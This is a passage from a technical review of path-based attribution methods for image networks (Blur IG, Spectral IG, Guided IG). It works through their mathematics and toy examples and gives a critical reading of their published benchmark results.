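$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(x,y) = \int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial L(x,y,\alpha)}\; \frac{\partial L(x,y,\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\; d\alpha .$$

The second factor is the rate at which the pixel changes as the blur changes. To find it, treat the image as continuous and take a single wave $\cos(\omega x)$ with a period of $P = 2\pi/\omega$ pixels. Blurring keeps the period and multiplies the contrast by $e^{-\alpha\omega^2/4}$. Differentiating by $\alpha$ then multiplies the wave by $-\omega^2/4$, while the Laplacian $\nabla^2$, the sum of the second derivatives along the two axes, multiplies it by $-\omega^2$. So

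$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L .$$

Since any image is a sum of waves, the equation holds for all images. It is the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads through a plate. Lindeberg writes it with 1/2 in place of 1/4 because he measures blur by $s$, which grows half as fast as $\alpha$.

The contrast factor also shows how the path orders detail. In terms of $\sigma$ and $P$ it equals $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$, which gives the following values for a coarse wave and a fine one:

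| Blur $\sigma$ (pixels) | Contrast left, period 64 | Contrast left, period 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 73% | 0% |
| 4 | 93% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 29% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 73% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At $\sigma = 4$ the coarse wave is almost at full amplitude and the fine one has barely appeared. On a straight-line path from a black image, both would approach full amplitude at the same rate.

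The ordering changes how the two waves share the credit. Suppose a network's output needs both waves and equals the product $ab$ of their contrasts, where $a$ is the contrast of the coarse wave, $b$ is that of the fine wave, and each runs from 0 to 1. The straight line gives each wave half the credit. On the blur path $b = a^{64}$, because the periods differ by a factor of 8 and the exponent depends on the square of the period. The coarse wave receives $\int_0^1 a^{64}\,da = 1/65$, about 1.5%, and the fine wave gets the rest. If either wave alone is enough, with output $\min(1, a+b)$, the coarse wave receives about 95%. A coarse-to-fine path thus gives fine detail most of the credit when the output needs both scales, and gives coarse structure most of it when either scale is enough. Neither split is wrong, but anyone reading the map should know that the split depends on the path.

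Xu and colleagues approximate the integral with equal steps in $\alpha$. (Their printed sum also lacks the minus sign needed for integrating towards smaller $\alpha$.) With a maximum blur of $\sigma = 35$ pixels and 200 steps, each step would be 12.25 units of $\alpha$, so the last would jump from $\sigma \approx 2.5$ to the fully sharp photograph. About 85% of the contrast of the period-8 wave would appear in that step. Equal steps in $\sigma$ avoid the jump and leave the integral itself unchanged.

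### Attribution by position and scale

Blurring and then taking the Laplacian gives the same result as filtering the photograph once with the Laplacian of the Gaussian, $\nabla^2 G$. Xu and colleagues use this to rewrite the method as

$$\mathrm{BlurIG} = \frac{1}{4}\int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial L}\cdot \big(\nabla^2 G * z\big)\; d\alpha ,$$

where $*$ stands for filtering. The Laplacian of the Gaussian is a standard edge detector. It responds most strongly to waves of one period and weakly to much longer or shorter ones. Maximising $\omega^2 e^{-\alpha\omega^2/4}$ over $\omega$ puts that period at $\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma$, or about 4.4 times the blur width, so at $\sigma = 4$ the filter picks out structure that repeats about every 18 pixels.

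The gradient factor shows where in the image the network is sensitive, and the filter factor isolates the structure that comes into focus at the current scale. Summing the contributions separately for each range of $\alpha$ gives a series of maps from coarse to fine. For a photograph of a jackfruit, the coarse maps showed the stem and overall shape, and the fine maps showed the spiky skin.

The filter also determines which pixels can receive credit. A black pixel gets exactly zero on the straight line from black, but on the blur path it can receive credit if it differs from its surroundings. A pixel in the middle of a large even area changes only while the blur is wide enough to reach the area's border. Edges change a lot, so the map would be brighter along them even if the network's gradient were random noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* criticises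 Blur IG's maps for this bias, saying they tend to follow the object's silhouette. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the bias themselves. On a photograph of a baboon, integrated gradients highlighted the pink face when it started from a greyscale copy and light areas when it started from black, while Blur IG highlighted the shape of the head and limbs.

### What the scale-space axioms restrict

Xu and colleagues worry that a path may add features that the photograph does not contain. The score may then change because the network detects those features, and the map will highlight an object that isn't there. They justify Blur IG with scale-space theory, a branch of image processing that studies families of progressively smoothed images. Lindeberg (1997) recounts in *Causality* that Jan Koenderink required that smoothing never create new level surfaces (sets of points, across position and scale,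 with equal brightness). This causality requirement, together with the condition that all positions and scales be treated alike, leads to the diffusion equation.

Xu and colleagues use causality to mean that a pixel that is a local maximum must not get brighter as the blur increases, and a local minimum must not get darker. The diffusion equation guarantees this. At a local maximum the second derivatives are zero or negative, so $\nabla^2 L \le 0$ and the pixel cannot brighten. At a local minimum the signs are reversed.

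Averaging doesn't always make an image simpler. Lindeberg's *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals* gives the example of a row of pixels $2, -3, 2$ surrounded by zeros, which has three local extrema. Replacing each pixel by the plain mean of itself and its two neighbours gives $\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23$, which has five. Weights of $\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14$, which are closer to a bell curve, leave three.

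Blurring never creates new extrema in a one-dimensional signal, but it can in an image. Causality is often summarised as "blurring creates no new extrema", and Xu and colleagues describe their path this way, illustrating it with the one-variable function $x^2+1$. *Scale-space for N-D discrete signals* (Lindeberg, 1994) gives a counterexample for images, due to Lifshitz and Pizer, in which a deep valley separates two hills of different heights. A narrow ridge slopes down from the higher top to the lower one, so the lower top is not a local maximum, because one can walk uphill from it along the ridge. Blurring wears down the narrow ridge much faster than the broad hills, and the lower hill eventually becomes a new local maximum. Lindeberg reports that in two dimensions every nontrivial kernel can create new extrema. Only the weaker guarantee, about existing extrema at each moment, holds for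 images.

Fading to black, by contrast, creates no new extrema in any number of dimensions, because it multiplies all pixels by the same number. Xu and colleagues grant this but object that fading darkens minima, which breaks the causality condition, although the contrast around those minima shrinks at the same time. The case against a noise baseline is stronger. The path from noise can contain extrema that are not in the photograph, and Xu and colleagues blame these extrema for the spurious spots in an attribution map of a starfish.

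Their central theorem is that the Gaussian is the only kernel that satisfies causality, is symmetric, varies continuously with the scale, and has the semigroup property, meaning that blurring by $\alpha_1$ and then by $\alpha_2$ equals blurring once by $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$. They state it for sums over pixels and cite Lindeberg's work on discrete signals, but his theory gives a different kernel for a pixel grid. In one dimension its weights are $e^{-t}I_n(t)$, where $t$ is the scale and $I_n$ is a modified Bessel function. A Gaussian sampled at the pixels can violate the axioms. Lindeberg's 2023 comparison found that the sampled Gaussian is a very good approximation once $\sigma$ exceeds about one pixel and a very poor one at much finer scales. The last part of the path passes through these finer scales, and Lindeberg notes that deep networks often seem to classify images by very fine texture.

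The axioms limit the choice of blur, but they don't show that blurring beats a path that isn't a blur, and they place no condition on the network $F$. They concern extrema of brightness, whereas the network can treat a smooth blob as an object. Along the blur path for photographs of lemons, Xu and colleagues found that the label the network most often gave just before "lemon" was "ping-pong ball". The photographs contained no ping-pong balls and the blur obeyed causality throughout, yet the network detected a different object, which is what the axioms were meant to prevent. The axioms also don't keep the path away from places where the gradient has a large component perpendicular to the path. The theorem is a good reason to choose a Gaussian over a box filter, but experiments are needed to show that Blur IG describes the network better.

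### Results on photographs, retinas and sound

Xu and colleagues found that, for an Inception-ResNet-v2 classifier trained on ImageNet, most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" built up between blur scales $\sigma = 6$ and $\sigma = 3$, and most of that for "Maltese dog" between $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 0$. A likely reason is that telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail. Object size does not explain the difference, because the dogs fill about as much of the frame as the bridges do.

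Running the network on a series of blurred copies would show the same contrast without gradients, because by completeness the attributions from $\sigma = 6$ to $\sigma = 3$, summed over all pixels, equal the change in the class score between those two blurred images. Blur IG also shows where in the image each share of that change falls. A late rise for the Maltese dog doesn't mean that coarse shape is unimportant to the prediction, since in the product example above the fine wave received nearly all the attribution although the output depended on both waves.

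They also tested whether the images on the path look natural to the network. For 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes, they followed the path towards the photograph and noted the last wrong label before the network settled on the right one. They then measured the distance from this label to the true one in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, by adding the steps from each label to their lowest common ancestor. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for integrated gradients from a random baseline.

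The significance test was a paired $t$-test across the 100 classes, with the null hypothesis that the average difference is at most 0.25. The result, $t = 1.674$, only just exceeds the 5% threshold of 1.660. The paper gives no reason for the margin of 0.25. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.2, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 around the difference of 0.58. The difference is therefore clearly above zero, but small compared with a typical distance of 9. WordNet distance also does not always match visual similarity. On the straight path, the usual last label before "lemon" was "jackfruit", which is closer to lemon in the tree than "ping-pong ball" is, although a ping-pong ball looks more like a lemon. For the junco, a small bird, the straight path's usual label was "stingray", which is unrelated both in the tree and in appearance.

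For an Inception-v1 network, the localisation scores compare the maps with boxes around the object in 9,684 ImageNet photographs. For a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, they compare the maps with segmentation masks for 141 retinal photographs. The comparison includes Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, and XRAI, which divides the photograph into regions and scores each by its integrated gradients. F1 combines the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the mask with the share of the mask that is highlighted.

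| Method | ImageNet AUC | Retinopathy AUC | Retinopathy F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, random baselines | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |

On ImageNet, Blur IG gains 0.028 over integrated gradients from a black baseline, but averaging the straight-line path over black and white baselines already gains 0.019, so most of the improvement doesn't require changing the shape of the path. XRAI scores highest by a wide margin, and its advantage comes from dividing the image into regions, which it does without using the network. Xu and colleagues say that this sacrifices faithfulness for visual coherence. If they are right, a higher score on this measure may not mean a more faithful explanation, and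 that doubt also applies to Blur IG's smaller lead.

On the retinal photographs, Blur IG has the best AUC by 0.003, with only 141 images and no error bars, and all three versions of integrated gradients beat it on F1. In one of two photographs that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail, integrated gradients from a random baseline highlighted a bright spot caused by a camera fault, while Blur IG highlighted the lesions and did not highlight the spot. A doctor would prefer the Blur IG map, but it doesn't show whether the spot affected the network's output. Xu and colleagues could have tested that by removing the spot and running the network again.

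Xu and colleagues did try something close to this for a carton that the network labelled "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while the other methods highlighted the top of the carton. When they showed the network containers of similar shape and colour without such a label, it classified them as water jugs. This is a single case, and the containers differed in more than the label, but it is the only test in the paper that uses the network's behaviour to choose between two maps.

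The sound experiment used a modified ResNet-50 that labels recordings from their spectrograms, which plot frequency against time. As the blur on a violin recording increased, the network's top label changed from violin to synthesizer to singing bowl, then to sine wave and silence. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the path is natural, because a synthesizer and a singing bowl sound smoother than a violin. The network also labelled the unblurred recording "music", apparently using different evidence than for "violin". In the attribution maps, high frequencies counted for "violin" and low ones against it, in a ratio of about 19 to −1, whereas for "music" the signs were reversed. Attributions summed over seven violin recordings showed a similar difference.

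The printed ratio for "music", −33 to 1, is probably in reverse order. If it listed high frequencies first, as the violin ratio does, then by completeness the music score would be lower for the sharp recording than for the blurred one, which does not fit the plot of the network's confidence. The frequencies are also positions on the vertical axis of the spectrogram, so ordinary integrated gradients would assign credit to them too, but the paper does not report whether that method's maps show the same split.

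### The baseline in a method without one

Blur IG still has a baseline, although Xu and colleagues list removing it among the method's advantages. The path starts at the blurred image $L(x,y,\alpha_{\max})$, and the attributions add up to $F(z)$ minus the output at that image. Xu and colleagues ask for an $\alpha_{\max}$ large enough that this image carries no information, which is the definition of a baseline. Blur IG does spare the user from having to choose between black, white and noise.

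The blurred starting image depends on two easily overlooked details: how the program handles edges and how much blur it applies. With unlimited blur, mirroring the photograph at its edges produces a uniform field of the average colour, while filling the outside with black produces a black image. A uniform blue field may still give a classifier evidence of sky or sea. With limited blur, more of the photograph remains. At $\sigma = 35$ pixels, which *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* used when it tested Blur IG, a wave whose length equals the width of a 224-pixel image keeps 62% of its contrast. The explanation measures changes from the network's response to this blurred image, so no pixel receives credit for that initial response.

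The claim also makes it hard to tell what the path contributes. If a picture consists of a single wave, blurring only lowers its contrast, so Blur IG visits the same images as a straight line from uniform grey and gives the same attributions. The two paths differ only when a picture has structure at several scales. Comparing Blur IG with a straight line from the same blurred image would isolate that effect, but the localisation table has no such row. The Spectral IG paper comes close to making this comparison. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a blurred baseline raised the straight line's DiffID from 0.156 to 0.304, while Blur IG scored 0.312 in the paper's main comparison.

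### Adding the strongest components first

Spectral IG keeps the baseline as an explicit choice, usually black, and orders the difference between photograph and baseline by strength. For each colour channel, this difference is a matrix $\Delta = x - x'$ with one entry per pixel. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits it into a sum

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{R} d_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

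Each component $u_i v_i^{\top}$ is a pattern whose rows are all multiples of $v_i^{\top}$, with the multiples given by the entries of $u_i$. The singular value $d_i$ is the pattern's strength. The sum of the first $k$ components, each scaled by $d_i$, is the closest approximation to $\Delta$, in squared error, that $k$ such patterns can achieve. In a typical photograph, the strong components represent the broad layout and the weak ones represent texture and noise.

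Switching the components on one after another would make the path jump, so the method fades each of them in over a window. Component $i$ has the weight

$$\phi_i(\alpha) = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{\alpha - s_i}{\omega},\, 0\right),\, 1\right), \qquad s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{d_1}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ again runs from 0 to 1 and the overlap $\omega$ is the width of the window. The path is $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\, d_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$. With $\omega = 1$ all components start together and the path is the straight line. As $\omega$ shrinks towards 0, the components enter in strict order. The default is $\omega = 0.4$.

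A component half as strong as the strongest one ($d_i/d_1 = 0.5$) starts to fade in at $s_i = 0.6 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.3$ and is complete at $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$. Halfway through the path, its weight is $(0.5-0.3)/0.4 = 0.5$. The strongest component fades in from 0 to 0.4, and a very weak one from 0.6 to 1.

A picture of four pixels has just this ratio. With a black baseline,

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

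and the singular values are 1 and 0.5. The first component is an even grey and the second is the contrast between the pixels.

| $\alpha$ | Light pixels, Spectral IG | Dark pixels, Spectral IG | Light pixels, straight line | Dark pixels, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.525 | 0.175 |
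| 1.0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

The picture is a plain grey that brightens evenly until $\alpha = 0.3$, when the pixels start to separate. The dark pixels overshoot their final value of 0.25 and come back down, which can give them negative attributions, as with the overshooting path for $x_1 x_2$. Blur paths can also overshoot, for example at a dark pixel in a bright neighbourhood. Lerma and Lucas's symmetry theorem assumes that each feature moves steadily in one direction, so it does not apply to either method.

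The formula also limits how strict the ordering can be. Components a tenth and a hundredth as strong as the top one start at 0.54 and 0.594, so they fade in almost together. When one component dominates, as overall brightness often does with a black baseline, the path adds that component first and then most of the others at nearly the same rate.

Strong components are also not always coarse. A fine checkerboard across the whole photograph is a single component, because every row is the same alternating pattern, with or without its sign flipped. If its contrast is strong, Spectral IG adds it early, whereas Blur IG would leave it until the end. A diagonal bar one pixel wide splits into as many components as it has pixels, all equally strong, so Spectral IG fades it in along a straight line. The paper acknowledges that the decomposition ranks patterns by energy, not frequency, and that the coarse-to-fine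 order is a tendency of natural images. In its plots of the frequencies along the path, low frequencies do tend to come first.

The paper describes its path as optimal but adds that this refers to how the path reconstructs the image, and that only tests can establish whether the attributions are faithful. Strictly, only the version with hard jumps is optimal, because once the components overlap, the images along the path are no longer the closest approximations for a given number of patterns. In the paper's tests, the hard-jump version scored an average DiffID of 0.312, against 0.405 for the overlapping one, although jumps also make the numerical integral less accurate.

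Other tests in the paper suggest that coarse-to-fine order does not fully explain its results. Replacing the singular components with cosine waves, wavelets or a pyramid of blurred images kept that order but lowered the average DiffID to between 0.273 and 0.351. The method also worked less well on text, where the matrix holds the numerical codes of successive words and a strong component need not capture the gist of a sentence. With a narrow overlap of 0.1, Spectral IG scored below ordinary integrated gradients in three of four text settings. Its scores approached or matched those of ordinary integrated gradients when the overlap was wide enough to make the path nearly straight.

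## Guided integrated gradients: moving the least sensitive features first

Blur IG and Spectral IG choose their paths from the photograph and the baseline alone, so those paths can pass through regions where the network's output is steep. Guided IG, which Kapishnikov and colleagues presented in 2021, uses the network's gradient at every step to move only the pixels to which the output is currently least sensitive, leaving the others for later. In the abstract on Google's research site, Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute the straight line's problems to nearby "adversarial examples", meaning slightly altered images with very different scores. Guided IG is meant to avoid these images.

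### The objective

Kapishnikov and colleagues measure the noise of a path by its total absolute attribution:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}}(\gamma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, \gamma_i'(\alpha) \right| d\alpha .$$

Without the absolute value bars, this would be the sum in the completeness proof, which is the same for every path. With the bars, positive and negative shares can't cancel, so the total is at least $|F(x) - F(x')|$. It reaches that minimum when no share anywhere on the path has the opposite sign to the overall change in output.

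In the ridge example, $x_1$ contributes 3 along the straight line and $x_2$ contributes 2 in absolute value, for a total of 5, although the output rises by only 1. Moving $x_2$ first reduces the total to about 1.04.

The ideal path would have the smallest total, but finding it requires knowing the network's output at every point of the input space, and each gradient only describes how the output changes near a single image. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore call the problem infeasible and use a greedy approximation, which takes the step that looks best at each point, regardless of its effect on later steps.

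The objective penalises cancellation but doesn't determine how to divide credit among features that all help. For $F = x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, every path on which neither feature moves backwards has a total of exactly 1, so the attributions $(1/2, 1/2)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are all equally good under the objective. Such paths also tie for any other function that never falls when a feature increases. In these cases, the greedy rule alone determines the split.

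### The greedy rule

The algorithm starts at the baseline with all attributions at zero and takes a fixed number of steps, 200 in the paper's experiments. The remaining distance is the sum, over all pixels, of the absolute difference between the current image and the photograph. With 200 steps, each step has to remove 1/200 of the original distance. It does so as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
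2. Leave out the pixels that have already reached their final values. Of the rest, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradient.
3. Move the selected pixels towards their final values, each by the same fraction of the distance it has left, until the step's quota is used up. If they all arrive before that, select the next 10% by the same gradient and carry on.
4. Add to each moved pixel's attribution its gradient multiplied by the distance it has just moved.

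Suppose the original distance is 1,000 units and each step must remove 5. If the selected pixels have 20 units left between them, each moves a quarter of its remaining distance. If they have only 2 units left, they all move all the way to their final values, and the next group covers the other 3 units. The path ends when every pixel matches the photograph. The formal definition is the limit of this procedure, in which only the feature with the smallest absolute gradient moves at any moment, and tied features move together.

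On the ridge function, the gradient at the baseline is $(1, 0)$, so $x_2$ moves first. The partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ stays smaller in magnitude than the one with respect to $x_1$ until $x_2 = 1$, so $x_2$ reaches 1 before $x_1$ starts to move. The attributions are about $(1, 0)$, compared with $(3, -2)$ on the straight line. The rule also works on the function with a bump at the corner $(1, 0)$, because $x_2$ again moves first and the path never comes near the bump.

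Every pixel has to complete its journey sooner or later, though, so the rule doesn't avoid the pixels with large gradients but postpones them. That helps if their gradients have settled down by the time their turn comes, which no local rule can know in advance. An unfavourable case is

$$F = x_1 + 3 x_2 \sin(\pi x_1),$$

again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. At the start $x_2$ has zero gradient, so it moves first and earns nothing. With $x_2$ at 1, the output then climbs to 3.5 and drops back to 1 as $x_1$ moves. The total absolute attribution is 6.0, against 5.0 for the straight line and 1 for moving $x_1$ first. On its own objective, then, the greedy rule can do worse than the line it is meant to improve on. (The attributions themselves come out as a harmless $(1,0)$, because the rise and fall belong to the same feature and cancel.)

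A second mismatch is that the objective multiplies each gradient by the distance moved, while the rule uses only the gradient. A pixel with a small gradient that is far from its final value may add more to the total than one with a large gradient that is close to its final value.

### Path length, computing time and anchors

Each feature on the Guided IG path moves only towards its final value, so the path is as long as the straight line if length is measured by adding up the changes in all features. Its Euclidean length can be up to $\sqrt{N}$ times that of the straight line, where $N$ is the number of features. In the unit square, moving one feature at a time covers a distance of 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, which reaches this limit. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is a factor of 388.

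A longer path is harder to integrate accurately, and it passes through odder images. Halfway along the straight line from black, the image is a dim copy of the photograph. Halfway along the Guided IG path, some pixels have their final colours and others are still black. Kapishnikov and colleagues accordingly consider a second objective, which adds a penalty for straying from the line $\gamma^{\mathrm{IG}}$:

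$$\ell_{\text{noise}} + \lambda \int_0^1 \big\lVert \gamma(\alpha) - \gamma^{\mathrm{IG}}(\alpha) \big\rVert \, d\alpha .$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the original objective, and a very large $\lambda$ forces the path back onto the straight line.

In practice, Guided IG makes the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. $K$ anchors divide the line into $K+1$ segments. The algorithm runs separately on each segment and adds up the attributions, so completeness still holds.

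An anchor may lie in a steep region, and adding anchors makes this more likely. In the ridge example, every anchor would sit on the slope between trench and ridge, and with enough of them the attributions return to $(3,-2)$. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, object that anchors bring back the dependence on the noisy line that the method was meant to remove.

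Guided IG needs about as many gradients as the straight line, but it has to compute them one after another, because it needs the gradient at one image to construct the next. On the straight line, all 200 images are known beforehand, so a graphics processor can handle them in one batch. Guided IG can still process different photographs in parallel. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed both methods on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and found that Guided IG took 0.344 seconds and integrated gradients took 0.207.

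### Small changes in the baseline

The greedy rule is unstable when the effect of each of two features depends on the other's value. In the earlier example $F = x_1 x_2$, with the input at $(1,1)$, each feature's gradient equals the other feature's value, so both gradients are zero at the baseline $(0,0)$. Because they are tied, the features move together and each receives half the attribution.

If we raise the baseline value of $x_1$ to 0.01, which is two or three grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the gradient for $x_1$ is still 0, but the gradient for $x_2$ is now 0.01, so $x_1$ moves first. The gradient for $x_1$ stays at 0 as long as $x_2$ is 0. So $x_1$ moves all the way to 1 and receives no attribution, and then $x_2$ moves with $x_1$ at 1 and receives all the attribution.

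| Baseline | Guided IG | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.01, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| (0, 0.01) | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |

A change of one millionth would have the same effect as a change of 0.01, because whichever feature is ahead has the smaller gradient and the rule moves it further ahead. The even split at $(0,0)$ agrees with a proof by Kapishnikov and colleagues that the method preserves symmetry, though Sarpong and Commey deny that it does. But the example shows that a tiny change can upset an even split.

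The rule is stable when either feature is enough on its own. For $F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, the gradients are $1 - x_2$ and $1 - x_1$. The feature that lags behind has the smaller gradient, so the rule moves it until it catches up, and the two then move together. Starting from $(0.01, 0)$, the attributions are $(0.49, 0.50)$.

Guided IG first reveals the features with the smallest gradients at that moment. The product example suggests that these may not be the least important features, although Kapishnikov and colleagues describe them that way when they illustrate the path on a photograph of a flower pot. In the second row of the table, $x_1$ has a gradient of zero only because $x_2$ is still missing, and without $x_1$ the output would stay at zero.

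It is unclear how often image networks behave like the product. A classifier that responds to an eye and a beak together, but to neither alone, would be one example. Shifting the baseline by a few grey levels and comparing the maps would test this directly. The paper instead compares average scores for quite different baselines, and these averages can stay the same even when individual maps change greatly.

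### Scores on photographs and retinas

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the method on three ImageNet classifiers, on Open Images and on a network that detects diabetic retinopathy. They kept only photographs whose annotated class was among the network's top five predictions, which left 3,965 images for the Inception classifier. They also used 5,000 photographs from Open Images that met the same condition, and 165 retinal images. In the table, the localisation scores use a black baseline, and the SIC scores average over a black and a white one.

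| Method | Localisation, ImageNet (Inception) | Localisation, Open Images | Localisation, retinopathy | SIC, ImageNet (Inception) | SIC, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 | 0.371 | 0.537 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.694 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.516 | 0.634 |
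| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.701 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.690 | 0.615 | 0.865 | 0.551 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 | 0.739 | 0.662 |

On ImageNet, Guided IG without anchors raises the localisation score from 0.655, the score for integrated gradients, to 0.712. The edge detector, which compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and never runs the network, scores 0.610. Guided IG therefore more than doubles integrated gradients' lead over the edge detector, from 0.045 to 0.102. On Open Images, though, the edge detector beats integrated gradients by 0.049, so a map can do fairly well on this measure without containing any information about the network.

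SIC does use the network, and the SIC gain on ImageNet is much smaller, from 0.499 to 0.516. The baseline doesn't explain the difference, because the localisation gain is even larger, from 0.667 to 0.738, with the black and white baselines used in the SIC test.

On Open Images, with those same two baselines, Guided IG without anchors raises localisation from 0.572 to 0.625 but lowers SIC from 0.694 to 0.634. Its maps agree better with the outlines people drew, but their highest-ranked pixels are less effective at restoring the network's prediction. For faithfulness, the fall in SIC matters more, even though testing a network on altered images has drawbacks.

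Adding 40 anchors reverses the loss, raising the SIC score to 0.734 on Open Images and 0.551 on ImageNet, but localisation on ImageNet falls steadily as the number of anchors grows. A compromise between the straight line and the unanchored guided path therefore beats both on SIC. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the straight line causes the trouble and that a path should avoid it.

Guided IG fails most on the retinal images. Without anchors, the localisation score drops from 0.833 to 0.619, which is below the edge detector. Twenty anchors raise it to 0.863. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the method seems to rely on anchors there, but they don't explain why. Without anchors, the score on these images also varies with the baseline. It is 0.619 from black, 0.544 from black and white, and 0.510 from two random baselines, which is about what a random map would get. Integrated gradients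 never falls below 0.791. These results conflict with the paper's claim that Guided IG performs well whatever the baseline.

Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a default, which is sensible given these tables. But they chose that number using the same results they report, so it may not suit other kinds of images.

SmoothGrad averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. With a straight path, it scores 0.773 for ImageNet localisation, an improvement twice as large as Guided IG's. Combining it with Guided IG without anchors adds only 0.003. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the two methods probably remove the same noise. If so, smoothing can provide most of the guided path's benefit on this measure, though it requires repeating the calculation for every noisy copy. On the retinal images, smoothing lowers the score to 0.637, as much as the unanchored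 path does.

### The closed-path test

Because the correct attributions aren't known, Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed a case where they could argue for what they should be. They define the true attribution between two images as the average attribution over all possible paths from one to the other. If the two images are the same, every path has a reverse with exactly the opposite attributions, so the average is zero for every pixel.

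They then went from an image $A$ to a random point $B$, on to another random point $C$, and back to $A$. They applied each method to the three legs separately, added up the results, and counted any nonzero total on a pixel as error. The test covered 200 ImageNet photographs with 50 random loops each.

| Mean squared error per feature | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
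| Guided IG | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

On Inception the error falls by a factor of four. Since the correct answer is zero, however, any method with smaller attributions has an advantage. Making every attribution half as large would cut the squared error to a quarter, which is roughly the improvement on Inception. Guided IG aims to keep absolute attributions small, and the error around the loop can't exceed the totals of the three legs:

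$$\sum_i |a_i(\text{loop})| \;\le\; \ell_{\text{noise}}(A \to B) + \ell_{\text{noise}}(B \to C) + \ell_{\text{noise}}(C \to A).$$

Reducing $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ lowers this upper bound but doesn't guarantee a smaller error, because the error can lie anywhere below the bound. On a loop from $A$ to $B$ and back, the straight-line path retraces itself, so its error is exactly zero for every network. Guided IG may return by another route, and its error can then be large. For $F = x_1 x_2$, its attributions are $(0, 1)$ from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(1,1)$ and about $(-0.5, -0.5)$ on the way back, which sum to about $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

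The result shows that the method's attributions are more consistent around triangles of random points, which the objective alone doesn't guarantee. But it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A rule that ignores the gradient and gives every pixel an equal share of the change in output would have zero error on every triangle, because the output ends where it began. The test would be more informative if it divided each method's error by the typical size of that method's attributions on one side of a triangle, which the paper doesn't report.

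### The opposite rule

Zhang and colleagues propose almost the reverse of Guided IG. Their Salient Manipulation Path (SAMP) first moves the pixels expected to raise the output most. It multiplies each unfinished pixel's gradient by the distance the pixel still has to move, then changes the pixels with the largest products, leaving those that would lower the output until last.

The reasoning starts from a preference about the final map. The "Concentration Principle" asks for the path whose attributions have the largest variance,

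$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \bar a)^2 ,$$

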